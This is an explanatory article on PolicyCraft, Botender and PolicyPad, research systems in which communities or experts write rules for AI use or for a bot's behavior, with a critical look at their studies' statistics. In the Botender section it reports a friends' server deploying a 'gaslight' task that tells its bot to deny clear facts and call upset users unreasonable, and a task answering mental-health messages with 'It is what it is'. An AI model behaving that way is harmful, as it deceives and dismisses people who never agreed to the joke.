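# PolicyCraft: writing community rules about AI by debating concrete cases

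## What is PolicyCraft, and how does a group write rules with it?

PolicyCraft is an open-source, web-based system in which members of a community write their own rules by discussing and voting on concrete situations. Six researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington built it, and Kuo, Chen and colleagues presented it in *PolicyCraft* (2025), a paper for CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The lead author, Tzu-Sheng Kuo, worked on it as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. On his homepage, Kuo says his research aims to move AI development from its present top-down form toward processes that affected communities help run.

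In PolicyCraft, a policy is a written rule about what a community allows or disallows, such as a subreddit's rules on acceptable posts or a town's zoning regulations. In the system's one field study, students in two university classes wrote policies on their own use of generative AI in coursework. These policies were rules for people, and none were used to train or instruct a model. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) later applied the approach to an AI's own behavior.

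### Why groups struggle to write rules

Most communities get their rules from whoever runs them. In 2023 some moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, declared a strike after the company told them to stop removing AI-generated answers except in very narrow circumstances. DevClass, a news site for developers, reported that the moderators felt unable to check quality properly and objected that the company had forced the policy on them without proper consultation. Besides doubting that the policy suited the site, they were questioning its legitimacy, and that objection would have stood even if the policy had been a good one. Kuo and colleagues cite the strike as an example of how rules imposed from above can harm a community. They also cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who held that people affected by a rule should be able to take part in changing it.

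Letting everyone write policies creates a different problem. Policies tend to be abstract, so people can agree on the wording without noticing that they interpret it differently. For example, few students would object to a course policy that AI may support learning but not replace it. Two students who endorse that policy can still disagree about whether a classmate may have a chatbot summarize the week's reading. Wikipedia's policies on vandalism are clear, but its editors still interpret them differently when judging particular edits. Similarly, members of online communities accept a general rule, then resent it when moderators apply it to a situation the members had never considered.

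Examples help with this, and people already use them, but haphazardly. Someone proposes a policy with a particular incident in mind, and the group may discuss the wording without ever hearing about the incident that explains it. They may also never test the policy on a second incident. In PolicyCraft, the incident becomes an item on the page that others can read, vote on and attach to other policies.

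Two of PolicyCraft's designers, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, had worked with cases before. Their lab at the University of Washington ran six online workshops on legal advice, in which experts discussed what makes an AI's answer appropriate. These discussions guided the lab in expanding a few seed cases into a larger repository. The team took PolicyCraft's design goals from earlier research, then checked them in hour-long interviews with six people who had organized rule-making in a community. Two were senior moderators, from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and four wrote course or university policies at a major US university. Six interviews are a fairly thin check for a tool that its designers also want to offer to subreddits and local governments.

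### Labels and votes

A case in PolicyCraft is a short description of one concrete situation for the group to judge. When a case is attached to a policy, users give it a label of allowed, disallowed or ambiguous, based on how they read the policy's current wording. They also cast a case vote of allow, disallow or unsure, which records their personal view of what ought to happen regardless of the current policy.

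Kuo and colleagues open their paper with an illustration about reading responses, the short reflections that students hand in on assigned texts. A policy forbids all use of AI in writing them, but Min, a non-native English speaker, uses AI to correct her grammar. Her case is easy to label as forbidden because the policy bans all AI use. Students can still vote to allow it, and if most do, the group learns that it agrees about Min and that its policy is too broad. The revised policy in the illustration makes an exception for language assistance such as grammar correction.

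The same illustration has a harder case. Sam writes down his ideas in bullet points and has AI turn them into a full paragraph. Students who would let Min fix her grammar with AI can still disagree about Sam, and rewording the policy will not resolve that disagreement unless they discuss his case first.

Keeping the two records apart helps a group see what to work on. If its members want the same outcome, they can fix the wording, but if they are divided over the outcome, they need to argue about the case. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) provides some evidence from a simpler setting that this distinction is useful. Groups rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Chen and Zhang measured ambiguity and disagreement separately after a first round, then chose whether to add context or deliberation for each item. Among the most uncertain tenth of the items,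 ambiguity fell by 21.4% for the word pairs and 25.7% for the comments, and disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty on average but increased the other. Rating a comment is a much smaller job than drafting a rule, so these figures support the distinction more than they support any particular way of writing policies.

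PolicyCraft records case votes and labels differently, though. It tallies case votes, one per person, but keeps each label as a single shared entry that any user may overwrite. If ten students split evenly over how to read a sentence, users may see a changed label, a label of "ambiguous", or a new discussion thread, but not a five-to-five count. The system therefore counts disagreement about substance but only gives users a place to raise disagreement about wording.

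Each label applies to a case under one policy, so the same case can be labeled allowed under one policy and disallowed under another. Votes are attached to the case itself, so they are the same under every policy it is linked to.

In *Botender*, Kuo and colleagues connect this way of working with reflective equilibrium, a method that the political philosopher John Rawls proposed. People adjust their general principles or their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. The most helpful cases are those where a judgment conflicts with a principle or where people judge differently. PolicyCraft leans toward adjusting the principles, because its automatic alerts propose changes to the policy, while any change of mind about a case has to come from discussion.

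### From seed policies to the final vote

A community organizer (in a course, the instructor) begins by entering a few seed policies with cases attached. The seeds give people something to react to and set a norm for length, format and level of abstraction. In the field study, the instructors supplied three seed policies, chosen to range from a complete ban to unrestricted use, each with two cases.

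Members then look for faults. One seed policy let students use AI freely for coding assignments as long as they gave attribution. It had an attached case about Priya, who enters her assignment's requirements into an AI coding tool, pastes in the perfect code it produces, and adds a comment that an AI assistant helped. When the instructor later asks her what the code is for, she cannot explain it. The case was labelled "allowed" because Priya acknowledged the help. A student who thinks Priya should not have done this can vote to disallow the case without changing its label. One of the two classes ended with a coding policy that still allowed free use with attribution, but added that students should show they understand any code the AI produced.

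To criticize a policy, a user searches the shared repository for a case that the policy handles badly, or writes a new one. The user then sets the case's label, votes on the case and gives a reason for the vote. Other members can change the label if they read the policy differently, detach the case if they find it irrelevant, or attach more cases. Every case also goes into the repository, where anyone can vote on it.

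PolicyCraft compares each label with the votes on the case and shows a yellow alert when they do not match.

| Label on the case | What most voters want | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or disallowed | The opposite | An alert: the policy may need editing to match the majority |
| Ambiguous | Clearly to allow, or clearly to disallow | An alert: the policy may need editing to clarify the case |
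| Any | Most are unsure | No alert, because the case needs more discussion |

As the last row shows, the system holds back the alert, whatever the label, when people have not made up their minds about a situation, because revising the policy would only write their uncertainty into it. The rule depends on majorities and, as Kuo and colleagues describe it, has no minimum number of votes, so a handful of early voters can set off an alert. Each case shows how many members have voted out of the whole group, which lets a careful reader discount an early majority.

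To act on an alert, a member edits the policy's title or text. Before submitting the edit, the member checks whether the new wording changes the labels of any attached cases. If the edit makes a case's label match the majority view, the alert disappears, and everyone sees the new version immediately. Because the member who rewrites the policy also judges whether the rewrite worked, they can clear the alert by reading their own wording too generously. Anyone else can then change the label back.

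Members who find a gap in the existing policies can propose a new one. They can also start with a case that belongs to no policy, wait for votes, and then write a policy based on what people seem to want. A new policy needs at least one attached case to reach the final vote, and the page for creating policies includes a reminder of this.

In the last stage, editing closes so that members all vote on the same text. They vote each policy up or down anonymously and can add a reason, which everyone can read. The next step depends on the community. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyCraft cannot remove power differences, and that leaders in a hierarchical setting may still have to approve the result. In the two classes, the instructors refined the best-supported policies into the official course rules.

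### Who can see and change what

Members see how others voted on a case only after they have cast their own vote. Kuo and colleagues say this encourages participation, because people who would otherwise only read have to vote to see the result. Hiding the result probably also makes early votes less likely to sway later ones, though the paper does not make this argument.

Nobody can edit a case once it exists. If the author of Priya's case could later add that she did understand the code, people's earlier votes would have been about a different situation. Someone who wants that variation has to write a second case, and the group can then compare the two.

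By contrast, any member can rewrite any policy or label without asking permission. The designers wanted to encourage the kind of bold editing found on Wikipedia. If two people edit the same policy at once, the second to submit has to review the first one's changes and decide whether to include them. The full edit history is open to all, so anyone can see how a policy evolved and revert a change. Open editing is easier to allow in a class where everyone knows each other and the instructor grades participation, and Kuo and colleagues expect that other communities may need firmer moderation.

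Anyone who creates a case and votes to allow or disallow it must give a reason. The designers based this requirement on research which found that disagreement produces more ideas when people elaborate on their positions. Members who vote "unsure" can list arguments for each side, a feature taken from ConsiderIt, an earlier platform for weighing the pros and cons of a proposal.

Every policy and every case has its own discussion panel, which nudges people to notice whether they are arguing about a policy's wording or about a particular situation. Another panel, on the main page, is for general questions that don't belong to a single policy. Members get a notification when someone replies in a thread they have joined or changes a policy they follow.

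### The AI assistants

PolicyCraft includes three optional AI assistants, which run on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They help people draft text, and a user reviews every suggestion and can refine it, discard it or start again. The assistants follow prompts, which are natural-language instructions that steer a language model without retraining it. Kuo and colleagues wrote these prompts, and the organizer fills in the setting, which in the study was a student using AI in a course. The group does not write the prompts or vote on them.

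One assistant invents cases for a given policy. When asked for an illustration, it describes someone who either follows or violates the policy, and the system chooses which at random to keep the coverage balanced. When asked for a flaw, it uses one of three templates, also chosen at random. In the first, a person technically obeys the policy while undermining its purpose. In the second, a person tries in good faith to comply but technically breaks the policy. In the third, it is unclear how the policy applies to the person. These categories are useful even without a language model. Priya fits the first, and Min is close to the second.

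The assistant for revision takes a policy, a case and a reason. It first asks the user whether the case is unrelated to the policy or inherently ambiguous. If so, it offers other actions and leaves the wording alone. Otherwise, it proposes a small change that would make the policy allow or disallow the case. The assistant for new policies takes one or more cases the user has marked as allowed or disallowed, and drafts a policy that sorts them that way. Kuo and colleagues present all three assistants as a demonstration of how language models could fit into the process, and do not consider the prompts the best possible.

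### How one class rewrote its brainstorming policy

In the field study, a policy on students' use of AI to brainstorm course projects went through most of these steps. Its first wording let students use AI for help with ideas, as long as the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves".

Kuo and colleagues reproduce one case to illustrate this version. Omar types various prompts into a chatbot, picks an idea he likes without much thought, develops it as his own, and presents it in his project proposal as original thinking. The case was labeled "disallowed". Thirteen students had voted on it, and the published percentages work out to seven who would disallow it, four who would allow it and two who were unsure. The majority matched the label, so there was no alert, even though opinion was divided.

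Another case attached to the policy showed that the word "ultimately" settled little. Emily's group had brainstormed without success, so she gave a chatbot their discarded ideas and the assignment description. Within seconds it generated a great idea, which the group decided to use. The chatbot had produced the final idea from the students' raw material, and the case was labeled "ambiguous".

Then a student added a case that exposed a problem with the policy's first wording. In it, Alex comes up with a few ideas on his own and uses an AI tool to explore others. The tool suggests an innovative idea. Alex researches it extensively, evaluates whether it is feasible and relevant, modifies it, and makes it his project. The student who wrote the case believed that the policy disallowed what Alex did, since the idea had not come from him, but thought it should be allowed. All seven students who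 voted on the case wanted to allow it. Because the vote contradicted the label, the yellow alert appeared with its suggestion to edit the policy. The group had twenty students, so the alert was based on the votes of about a third of them.

One of the students rewrote the policy in response, and after further rounds of editing, a version won majority support. It still lets students use AI to brainstorm, but what is allowed no longer depends on where an idea came from. Instead, students must participate in major parts of the process. They can do so by improving or extensively researching ideas that the AI generated, or by using AI to improve their own ideas.

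This test differs from the first and sorts the cases better. Alex passes because of his research. Omar probably still fails. He developed the chatbot's idea, but he picked it without much thought, and the case mentions no extensive research or improvement to the idea. Emily's group has a fair claim under the provision on improving one's own ideas, though a strict reader could object that the chatbot replaced the discarded ideas more than it improved them. A second group in the same class used a baseline version of PolicyCraft, which had policy editing and discussion but no case features or AI assistants. Its policy of the same title required ideas to come ultimately from the students and told them to cite or screenshot any AI-generated ideas they used. Under that wording, Alex's project remains hard to defend, however well he documents it. The full-version group had Alex's case to consider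 when it worded its policy, but a single pair of policies cannot show that the case features caused the difference.

The new wording has weaknesses too. It doesn't specify how much research counts as extensive, and a student in Omar's position could change one detail of the chatbot's idea and claim to have improved it. In PolicyCraft, a classmate who noticed this would write up that scenario as the next case.

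## What did the study in two university classes find?

In both classes, students who used the full version of PolicyCraft supported a larger share of the policies they wrote and were less divided in their votes than students who used the baseline version. The study was short and compared only four groups, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Kuo and colleagues ran the study in two elective courses for undergraduate and graduate students on how people interact with technology. Two of the paper's co-authors taught the courses and were willing to let students shape the rules on using generative AI for coursework.

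### How the comparison worked

Each instructor randomly split their class into two groups. In Class 1, 20 students got the full version and 22 got the baseline. In Class 2, 12 got the full version and 14 got the baseline. The baseline had no case features or AI assistants, but students could still describe a concrete situation in a discussion thread. Both versions started with the same seed policies, though only the full version included the instructors' cases.

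The study took three days, with class sessions on the first and third. In the first session, students spent 45 minutes learning the system and starting to use it, with the two groups in separate parts of the room. The instructors encouraged them to write in the system instead of talking, partly to keep the groups from influencing each other. Before the second session, each student had to use the system in three separate periods and make at least seven contributions each time, including at least one new or edited policy. Students were graded on meeting this quota, not on what they wrote, and everyone met it. In the second session, they held the final vote, filled in a survey and discussed the results as a class.

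The quota was easier to fill in the full version, where a student could make three contributions by writing a case, giving a reason for a vote and attaching the case to a policy. Baseline students could contribute only through policies and discussion, which may have pushed them to propose more policies. The final vote had about 1.4 policies per student in each baseline group and a little over 0.9 in each full-version group. Kuo and colleagues note that baseline students spent more effort on policies that failed, but do not consider whether the quota encouraged this.

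### Support and agreement

| | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 1, baseline | Class 2, PolicyCraft | Class 2, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| Policies in the final vote | 19 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| Policies with majority support | 14 (74%) | 7 (23%) | 8 (73%) | 7 (37%) |
| Policies without it | 5 | 24 | 3 | 12 |
| Mean entropy of the votes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

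The study defined "majority" more strictly than usual. A policy's upvotes minus its downvotes had to exceed half the number of students in the group. If all 20 students in a group voted, a 15–5 result would fail, because the margin of 10 is exactly half, and 16–4 would pass. Skipped votes could also make a policy fail, since the threshold depended on the size of the group. In Class 1, one baseline policy passed with 16 upvotes and no downvotes in a group of 22, so six students didn't vote on it. Baseline students had more policies to vote on, so they may have skipped more of them.

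The percentages were similar in the two classes, but for different reasons. In Class 1, the full-version group passed twice as many policies as the baseline group. In Class 2, the full-version group passed eight and the baseline group passed seven, so the gap between 73% and 37% comes mostly from failed proposals. The full-version group had three and the baseline group had twelve. If the baseline group had also had only three, its rate would have been 70%. Fewer failures are still useful, because every failed proposal takes time to write and read, but this is a weaker result than a group finding more rules it wants.

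Kuo and colleagues used entropy to measure how divided each vote was:

entropy = −(p_u log₂ p_u + p_d log₂ p_d)

Here p_u is the share of votes that were upvotes, and p_d is the share that were downvotes. An even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0.

In the full-version group of Class 1, a policy that let students use AI to clarify course material received 18 upvotes and 1 downvote. Its p_u is 18/19, or about 0.95, and its p_d is about 0.05. The upvotes add 0.07 to the entropy and the downvotes 0.22, for a total of about 0.30. In the same group, a policy that would have required students to submit their chat logs received 4 upvotes and 13 downvotes. Its p_u is about 0.24 and its p_d about 0.76, which gives an entropy of about 0.79.

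Votes were mostly lopsided, even in the baseline groups. In Class 1, the baseline's average entropy of 0.64 is what a single policy would have if its voters split about 84 to 16, and the full version's average of 0.47 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10. In Class 2, the equivalent splits are about 89 to 11 for the baseline and 95 to 5 for the full version.

Entropy is the same, though, whether a lopsided vote favors a policy or opposes it. Unanimous rejection and unanimous approval both score 0, and the 4–13 vote on chat logs scores the same as a 13–4 vote would. Entropy therefore has to be read together with the number of policies that passed. Nearly three quarters of the policies in both full-version groups had majority support, so the low entropy in those groups mostly reflects agreement in favor.

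### Why might the case features have helped?

After the vote, students rated five statements about the process on a 7-point scale. Those who had used the full version gave a rating 0.91 points higher to the statement that they could easily understand why people agreed or disagreed with each other. A gap at least this large would be very unlikely if the version made no difference and the students' answers were independent (p = 0.006). One student said the votes on cases, together with the visible comments, made disagreements clear.

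Kuo and colleagues give figures for this statement only. The other four were about how easily students could collaborate, find flaws in a policy and fix those flaws, and how confident they felt about contributing. Testing five statements makes it more likely that one will show a significant result by chance, although the p-value of 0.006 would pass even if the usual threshold of 0.05 were divided by five. The paper does not report an improvement in finding flaws, which would have been more direct evidence for the design because exposing flaws is a main purpose of the cases.

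Whenever students created or edited a policy, they said whether a specific case or a general issue had prompted them, and whether they or someone else had raised it. Specific cases prompted 58% of these changes in the full version and 53% in the baseline, so students without the case features thought about concrete situations nearly as often. The larger difference was in the use of other people's cases, which prompted 32% of changes in the full version and 19% in the baseline.

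This result fits the idea behind PolicyCraft, that a case is more useful when the whole group can see it. But the design of the comparison partly explains the result, because students with a shared page of other people's cases will naturally respond to those cases more often, whether or not this leads to policies that win more votes. Kuo and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the expected direction and so reaches significance more easily.

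The AI assistants probably contributed little. The 32 students with access to them used them only 26 times in three days. Some found them helpful for thinking through both sides of a case or drafting a policy. Others preferred to discuss situations from their own lives, and one complained that the AI-generated cases were too similar and less reliable.

### Clearer rules, but more to keep track of

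A group may support policies that aren't good, so Kuo and colleagues recruited university students who had not been in the study to rate the policies. Each rater compared two sets of successful policies from the same class, one from each version, without knowing how students had developed them. The raters scored individual policies for quality, clarity and feasibility, and each set for comprehensiveness and coherence.

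The scores did not differ significantly between versions. Kuo and colleagues do not give the scores or the number of raters, so it is hard to tell whether the sets were about equally good or the survey was too small to find a difference. In written comments, one rater liked that the PolicyCraft set was organized by type of use, which made it easy to check whether a particular use was allowed. Another thought the set covered so much that students and instructors might lose track of it.

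The coding policies from Class 1 make both reactions understandable. The baseline group passed a one-sentence policy that let students use "specific AI tools" to fix coding errors but didn't name the tools. The full-version group allowed AI to produce a very broad outline of a program, but not a step-by-step one. It also let AI add comments to finished code if students reviewed them, and banned generating large chunks of code without verifying it. The longer policy is more likely to answer a student's particular question, but it also gives students more to remember.

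Some of the baseline policies hardly regulated AI use. One in Class 1 encouraged students to share their favorite AI applications on an online board. Another called on the instructors to explain which uses were acceptable, though the instructors were the ones who had asked that question.

The full-version sets also had problems. In Class 1, students passed two policies that allowed them to use AI to understand course concepts. Their policy on presentations prohibited the direct use of AI-generated text and images, but added in parentheses that students could use them if they cited them. PolicyCraft prompts users to check a policy against its cases, but has no step for checking policies against one another. Baseline students in Class 2 also repeated themselves, passing two policies that made students responsible for the accuracy of information from AI.

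Both instructors wrote down their impressions before reviewing the study's results. The Class 1 instructor thought the PolicyCraft set was much better than the baseline set, and was surprised by some of the policies, including a ban on most AI-generated grading and a "3-strike system" of penalties that started with a 50% cut to an assignment's score. The Class 2 instructor valued the nuance of the PolicyCraft set but found it repetitive and unfinished, and could not say which set was better overall. Both instructors were co-authors with a stake in the system, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise.

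They also wanted more help with combining and generalizing the policies. The Class 2 instructor suggested having students group similar policies before the final vote. Since PolicyCraft had no such stage, the instructors merged the policies themselves, asked students for comments in Google Docs, and adopted the results as official course rules. The figures for majority support therefore describe the students' drafts, not the final rules. Kuo and colleagues did not measure whether students understood or followed those rules during the rest of the semester.

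One remedy the researchers propose is to publish shorter policies alongside cases that community members wrote. They compare this to US courts, which use both written laws and past decisions. A short coding policy could state the general rule, while a case like Priya's would show that attribution is not enough if a student cannot explain the code. This seems better than turning every lesson from the cases into another clause, though the study did not test it.

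### What can four groups establish?

Kuo and colleagues also ran a regression on the entropy of all 80 policies. After adjusting for differences between the classes, they estimated that entropy was 0.19 lower for policies from the full version (p = 0.02). The regression treats the 80 policies as independent. But the students in each group read the same discussions, edited each other's work and voted on the same list, so one persuasive student could affect the votes on a dozen policies.

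This is a known problem in medical trials that assign people individually and then treat them in groups. Brown, Hedeker and colleagues (2022) simulated such trials in *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment*, using a treatment that had no effect. A standard test should have reported an effect 5% of the time, but it did so about 25% of the time when the analysis ignored the groups and differences between them accounted for a tenth of the total variation. The simulations used groups of 40 people and only one arm of the trial was grouped, so the exact figures do not carry over to PolicyCraft. The p-value of 0.02 is still probably too low, and the survey result has the same weakness.

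The number of groups matters as well. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, criticized an exercise trial that had tested each training program on a single campus. They argued that no analysis could separate the effect of a program from the effect of its campus, and that a trial needs at least two groups per condition. PolicyCraft's study has two groups per condition, one in each class. The random split makes it less likely that the groups differed from the start, but one group could still happen to work together better.

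A more cautious analysis would treat each class as one comparison. Mean entropy was lower with the full version of PolicyCraft, by 0.17 in Class 1 and 0.23 in Class 2. If the version made no difference, the full version would still have lower entropy in both classes about one time in four. A paired t-test, which also takes into account how similar the two gaps are, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The consistency is encouraging, but a third class could easily change the result.

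Even if the difference is real, the study doesn't show which feature produced it, because the full version added the seed cases, shared case repository, labels, case votes and alerts all at once. Perhaps students only needed a place to write down concrete examples, and the alerts made no difference. Researchers could test this by giving one group cases and case votes without labels or alerts, and comparing it with a group using the full system.

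People may also support rules simply because they helped write them. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that students in both versions took part in writing the policies, so participation alone cannot explain the gap. The full version may still have made students feel more influential, since it gave them more ways to contribute. The survey included a statement about confidence in contributing that could have helped test this, but the paper does not report the results.

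As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication or independent critique of the study. *Botender*, a later paper by Kuo and colleagues, uses automatically generated cases and does not repeat the classroom comparison. The closest independent work is *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026), which cites PolicyCraft but does not use it. That study had no comparison group; eight graduate students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, took part in three workshops and produced ten recommendations on AI use in coursework.

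Their experience still supports using concrete situations. The students' first recommendation was that instructors give examples of acceptable and unacceptable AI use for each assignment. They also tested their draft rules on a design task and found a flaw in one that required everyone to use the same AI tool and model. A participant pointed out that students who built their own tools would break it, and the final version called for equal access instead. The group found this problem without labels or alerts, which makes it harder to know how much those features add.

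Seki and colleagues also had fellow students lead the workshop discussions, with no faculty present, so that participants could speak openly. One participant admitted to having used ChatGPT for 80 to 90% of the work on some assignments. In the PolicyCraft study, the instructors introduced the system and graded participation. Students reluctant to reveal how they really used AI may have given their classmates milder cases to test the rules on.

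## Can the same method shape how an AI itself behaves?

Botender applies PolicyCraft's approach to the behavior of an AI. Members of a Discord server (a community on the chat platform) use it to write the instructions for a bot that replies to their messages. The students who used PolicyCraft were instead deciding what they themselves could do.

Kuo and colleagues built Botender because most communities either adopt bots made by outsiders, with few options for customizing them, or leave the design to the few members who can program. This can go wrong even when the programmers mean well. On Wikipedia, technically skilled editors built bots to undo vandalism, but the bots also discouraged new contributors.

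### What changes when a model reads the rules

A Botender bot has a list of tasks. Each task is a short prompt with a trigger, which describes when the bot should respond, and an action, which describes what it should do. For example, one group of friends deployed a task called "Woah, easy now". Its trigger is angry or aggressive language, and its action is to act like an old-time southern cowboy calming his horse. When someone posts a message, a language model compares it with the triggers of all the tasks. If one fits, the model writes a reply following that task's action.

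In PolicyCraft, members had to decide how a policy applied to a case and record their decision as a label. In Botender, the model decides, and each case shows a message in a particular channel, the task it triggered, and what the bot would say. Members then give the reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Botender therefore doesn't rely on editors to judge their own wording, as PolicyCraft did. Whoever wrote the cowboy task can't just decide that a grumpy message doesn't count as angry, because everyone can see whether the bot replied.

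However, the thumbs combine two judgments that PolicyCraft kept separate. A thumbs down may mean that the bot misread good instructions, or that it correctly followed instructions the voter dislikes. Members have to talk to find out which.

A change to the bot starts as a proposal, with a title, a short description and usually a first draft of the wording. Botender gives each proposal a page and a linked discussion thread on Discord. Any member with access can edit the wording, but must test an edit before saving it. During the test, Botender reruns all the saved cases with the new wording, which shows whether fixing one reply has spoiled another. It also generates new cases. The editor must vote on at least one case before saving the edit.

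By default, members can deploy a proposal once it has three upvotes, and the live bot then follows the new instructions. Members must vote on at least one saved case before they can support deployment, so they have seen some of the bot's behavior. But the threshold, as Kuo and colleagues describe it, counts only upvotes, so in a group of six, three people could deploy a proposal that the other three had voted against. Communities can change the threshold, but it doesn't otherwise adjust to the size of the server.

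### How Botender looks for flaws

People who are new to writing prompts tend to fix a prompt for the one conversation they have in mind and overlook the others. Botender therefore generates test conversations, which Kuo and colleagues call case-based provocations, to expose flaws in the bot's instructions or disagreements about them. It looks for three kinds of flaw, and the cowboy task could have all of them.

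| Flaw | How the cowboy task could have it | A message that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | "Angry" may or may not include frustration with a game | A player curses at himself after losing |
| Overly narrow wording | The trigger depends on angry language, so the bot may miss calm cruelty | Someone politely tells a teammate to let a talented person play |
| Unintended effect on the community | A joke can belittle a serious complaint | A member is furious that someone has been harassing her |

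A separate pipeline of language models handles each kind of flaw. The first model picks out a phrase in the trigger or action that could cause trouble. The second writes a realistic message to expose the problem and chooses a channel for it. Botender passes the message to the bot and records the reply. A third model then checks whether the message and reply clearly show the problem, and discards the case if they don't. If the ambiguity is in the action, for instance, the reply has to differ noticeably from the bot's usual one, not just slightly in tone. A final model selects the five most thought-provoking of the surviving cases from all three pipelines, avoiding near-duplicates.

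Botender selects troublesome cases, so a group cannot use them to estimate how often its bot goes wrong. A bot that replies badly to four out of five of these cases may still handle most ordinary messages well.

The generator also doesn't check for conflicts between tasks, just as PolicyCraft didn't check for conflicts between rules. One gaming server deployed a task that answers positive messages with an uplifting remark and a Chinese proverb, and another that answers overly positive messages with a hostile, gloomy one. A very cheerful message could plausibly trigger either.

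To test the generator, Kuo and colleagues recruited 90 people online who had experience with online communities. Each person reviewed one of nine prompts along with two sets of five cases, without knowing where either set came from. One set came from Botender's generator and the other from a language model instructed to write realistic test cases. Participants rated Botender's cases higher for revealing ways to improve the bot's instructions (4.1 on average, against 3.5) and for showing replies that people might disagree about (3.9 against 3.2). Most also chose Botender's set as revealing more problems. Several said that the other set mostly showed the bot working as intended.

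The researchers chose the nine prompts because they contained the flaws that Botender looks for, three for each kind of flaw. The study therefore shows that the generator can find these flaws when they exist, but its advantage may be smaller for prompts with other problems. The participants also had no stake in the bots and were guessing whether other people would disagree.

### Five days on six Discord servers

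In the field study, 31 people on six servers designed bots for their own communities over five days. They each received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day. Each group also had to deploy at least three tasks suited to its community.

| Server | Members | Participants | Proposals | Saved cases | Deployed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 166 | 18 |
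| Fans of an indie band | 17 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Research lab | 27 | 6 | 23 | 204 | 10 |
| Gaming community | 50 | 6 | 37 | 183 | 17 |
| Friends who socialize and play games | 66 | 5 | 28 | 165 | 16 |
| Student hackathon organizers | 429 | 6 | 14 | 68 | 4 |
| Total | 594 | 31 | 137 | 800 | 69 |

Participants gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 to the statement that their bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture. The band's bot, for example, greeted new fans in a sassy but morose style to match the band's sad country songs, and the lab's bot explained how to find the lab and register for dissertation research.

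Some groups did little more than the study required. The band and the hackathon organizers each deployed four tasks, but one was a greeting that comes with Botender, and the study required them to make the other three. The hackathon server is the best test of whether the approach works in a larger community, but only six of its 429 members took part.

Botender's generator produced 95% of the 800 saved cases, whereas PolicyCraft's students hardly used its AI assistants. The design of the two systems explains some of this difference. PolicyCraft's users had to ask for a generated case. Botender generates new cases every time someone tests an edit, makes the editor vote on a case, and saves any generated case that gets a vote. The 95% shows that generated cases fit easily into the work, but people did not necessarily prefer them to their own.

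Participants said that 59% of their edits addressed specific cases and 37% addressed general issues. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the generated cases helped people revise their prompts. But the field study had no comparison group. In the PolicyCraft study, which included a similar question, students without the case features cited specific cases nearly as often as students who had them. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) points out that research on AI agents in groups is still a small field, so there are few other studies to compare with.

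In the final survey, participants rated the cases more helpful for improving the bot (6.3 out of 7) than for revealing differences of opinion (5.5). The three people from the band's server reported little disagreement. On the gaming server, however, the cases helped settle a dispute over a task that mentioned religion. Members agreed to deploy the task after seeing that the bot's replies were appropriate.

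Seeing a bot's replies did not always stop a group from deploying a questionable task. A member of the close-friends server recalled that the group became hesitant about a "gaslighting" bot once they saw it dismissing people's feelings. Kuo and colleagues cite this as an example of cases persuading a group not to deploy a task, but their list of deployed tasks includes one called "gaslight". Its instructions tell the bot to deny clear facts and call upset users unreasonable. The same friends deployed a "health" task that answers messages about mental health with "It is what it is" half the time and with the best advice it can find the other half.

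All five members of that server took part in the study, so these tasks may be jokes that everyone understood. On the hackathon server, 423 people had no say in the bot's behavior, and one of them could receive a reply like this without knowing the joke. A vote among participants measures only what they want, and participants were a small minority in most of these servers.

Groups also deployed instructions that their bots couldn't follow. Botender's bots handle one message at a time and don't remember earlier ones, but one task was to act like a monkey for the next five messages, and another was to summarize the previous day's conversation. Testing was unlikely to catch this, because the generator throws out cases that need abilities the bot lacks.

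At the end, 30 of the 31 participants said they would like to keep using Botender. The exception was an administrator who wanted to remove tasks without needing other people's votes.

### Rules from therapists and lawyers

In *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote policies for how a language model behaves, not how people may use it. The policies cover situations such as conversations about mental health. A careless reply there matters more when the chatbot has millions of users. PolicyPad and Botender share four authors, and the final versions of both papers appeared at CHI in April 2026.

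The project began in early 2024 with 15 weeks of observing OpenAI workshops, in which nine mental health experts drafted rules for how the company's models should answer people who ask about their mental health. Over 19 sessions, the experts sorted example questions, proposed rules and voted on them. They had good discussions when they looked at concrete conversations, but spent a lot of time polishing wording. They also had no model that followed the draft rules, so they couldn't check what a rule would do. One expert worried that a rule that looked good might have unexpected consequences.

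In PolicyPad, a small group of experts edits a shared document while each of them privately tries out a model that follows the current draft. They test the model on cases written as conversations between a user and a chatbot. They can have the model answer again after an edit, or continue the conversation to see where it leads. They can also bring a case into the shared document and rewrite the model's reply together. A second model then suggests a rule that would make the model's reply more like theirs.

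Feng and colleagues evaluated PolicyPad with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting rules in PolicyPad and 25 minutes in a simpler baseline system, and the order varied between groups. The baseline had the same shared editor and the same model to experiment with, but no built-in cases, suggested rules or checklist of qualities a good policy should have. Experts could ask for a document with the opening messages of the cases when using the baseline.

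The main result is that 40 of the rules from PolicyPad were novel (52%), compared with 10 from the baseline (18%). To judge novelty, the researchers compared each rule with three existing sources: OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; the 2023 constitution for Anthropic's Claude, a written list of principles used to train it; and principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. A language model first screened the rules, keeping only those that counted as new under each of three definitions of novelty. Two members of the research team then judged the remaining rules.

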